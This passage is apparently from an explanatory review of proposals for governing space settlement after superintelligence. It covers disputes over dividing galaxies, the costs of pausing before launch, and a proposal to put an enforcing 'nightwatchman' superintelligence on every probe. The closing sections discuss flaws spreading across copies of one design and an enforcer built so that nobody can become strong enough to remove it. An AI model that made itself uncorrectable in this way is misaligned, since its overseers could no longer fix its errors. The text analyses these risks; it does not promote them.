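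The same reader worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the plan replied that tolerance has worked better than religious war, that settlers might have a right to leave, and that few groups would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. Wei Dai objected that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others might copy them to prove their own loyalty. The defender agreed that this would happen to some extent, but expected it to affect only a small share of the universe, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. Wei Dai's objection is stronger, because past beliefs changed partly when the people who held them died or began to doubt, and AI could prevent both.

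Another critic asked why the negotiators don't have superintelligent advisers work out what a good civilisation would be before dividing anything. In the scenario, such advisers already define torture and slavery precisely. One of the scenario's creators replied that people should probably hand most such questions to AI by then, and that the team had described a particular division to make the future easier to picture. The same creator conceded that AI systems might not become good at philosophy by default, and that the team should have thought about this more carefully. In the scenario, people have years to work on the problem with AI systems of roughly human ability.

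*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that today's property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. A claim to a galaxy depends on someone enforcing it, so the division of galaxies would need an enforcer before it could take effect.

### Pausing before the first launch

Countries could settle the solar system but agree to send nothing to other stars until people had thought about what they wanted to do there. Some writers call such a period a long reflection. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every society in history has made serious moral errors, and that settlers could spread such an error across the universe with no way to correct it.

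If stars stay useful for ten billion years, each year of delay loses about three parts in ten billion of the future's value. The last column adds a 0.01 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe that would not have happened, or would not have mattered, if people had launched immediately.

| Length of pause | Loss from delay alone | Loss with the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 part in 330 million | 0.1% |
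| 100 years | 1 part in 33 million | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 3.3 million | 9.5% |
| 1 million years | 0.03% | Nearly everything |

With the extra risk, a century of reflection would have to improve the future by about 1 percent to be justified, whereas even a tiny improvement would be enough without it. A 1 percent improvement is still plausible if early settlers would otherwise lock in a serious mistake, but the case for waiting a thousand years becomes much weaker.

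An early launch could reduce the risk by creating a refuge around another star. However, a settlement able to rebuild civilisation could probably also build probes and start the expansion that the pause was meant to postpone.

The pause would also have to hold. If everyone's probes travel at the same speed, whoever launches first arrives first everywhere, so one party that broke the pause could claim whatever it could defend. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for only a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years. A century-long pause would have to last longer than the Outer Space Treaty has so far. People might not spend the time reflecting, either. A reader of *AI 2040* asked whether a long reflection would really be a "Long Memetic War", in which everyone competed to spread their own beliefs.

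A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that people learn by experience as well as by thinking. Before leaving the solar system, they could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat. Going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's total output would take about nine such steps. If each took ten years, the total delay would put about one galaxy in 55 million out of reach. The experiment would reveal problems that come with wealth, but not those that appear only when settlers are millions of years' travel apart.

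### A nightwatchman on every probe

Distance makes ordinary law enforcement almost useless. If settlers conquered a neighbouring galaxy, others might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message to the nearest other star takes more than four years.

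Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes sending the enforcer with the settlers. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does little else. The paper develops a brief suggestion in *AI 2040* to put a superintelligence with a similar role on each probe.

Before the first launch, people would agree on a short universal code that forbids taking others' property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Every probe that could start a race or a spreading disaster would carry a nightwatchman to enforce it. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could go without one. Sending nightwatchmen later would be risky, because settlers might outrun or overpower them. If a probe left at 99 percent of light speed, a pursuer that set out a year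 later at 99.9 percent would take 110 years to catch it.

On arrival, the nightwatchman would make sure it stayed stronger than anyone else in the system. It would monitor large factories and inspect any new superintelligence, so that nobody could build a rival able to disable it. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also check that nobody was using computers to do anything the code prohibited. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves.

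The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run happy minds for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, running happy minds might look identical to running copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl could keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check at once. It could enforce the preservers' deal too, by stopping expanders from sending anything back to seize Earth. It might also collect taxes for purposes such as research or defence against aliens.

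Authorities at home could send updates, such as a new prohibition that everyone had voted for or a warning about a newly discovered danger. A vote that included Andromeda would take about five million years, because the question and the answers would each take two and a half million years to arrive. The most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. Updates about physical disasters may not be necessary, because Forethought expects people to learn which ones are possible before they leave, but changes in moral opinion are harder to anticipate.

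This is why Forethought worries about locking in a bad code. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress forever. Dangerous settlers could find loopholes in rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before choosing the final version, which is another reason to delay the first launch.

The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. With one at each of 2 × 10²⁰ stars, keeping the expected number of failures below one would require each to have less than a 5 × 10⁻²¹ chance of ever failing. Copies of a single design might share a flaw. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using the same one everywhere leaves a 1 percent chance that every system is vulnerable. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but there is a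 9.6 percent chance that at least one is. Using several designs is therefore safer if the main danger is local tyranny, but a single design is safer if a disaster could spread from one system to all the others.

Forethought accepts that the surveillance would have to be extensive and that some people would consider a future under it less free and less worth having. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies so far that a disaster in one could no longer reach another. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small share of people would live under surveillance. But nothing would then stop a ruler from torturing people within a single galaxy.

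The proposal depends on proving in advance that a nightwatchman will enforce the agreed code and never do anything else. Forethought thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems with such guarantees, but says it would probably oppose the plan without them. Any flaw would be extremely hard to correct, because the nightwatchman's job includes preventing anyone in its system from becoming strong enough to remove it.
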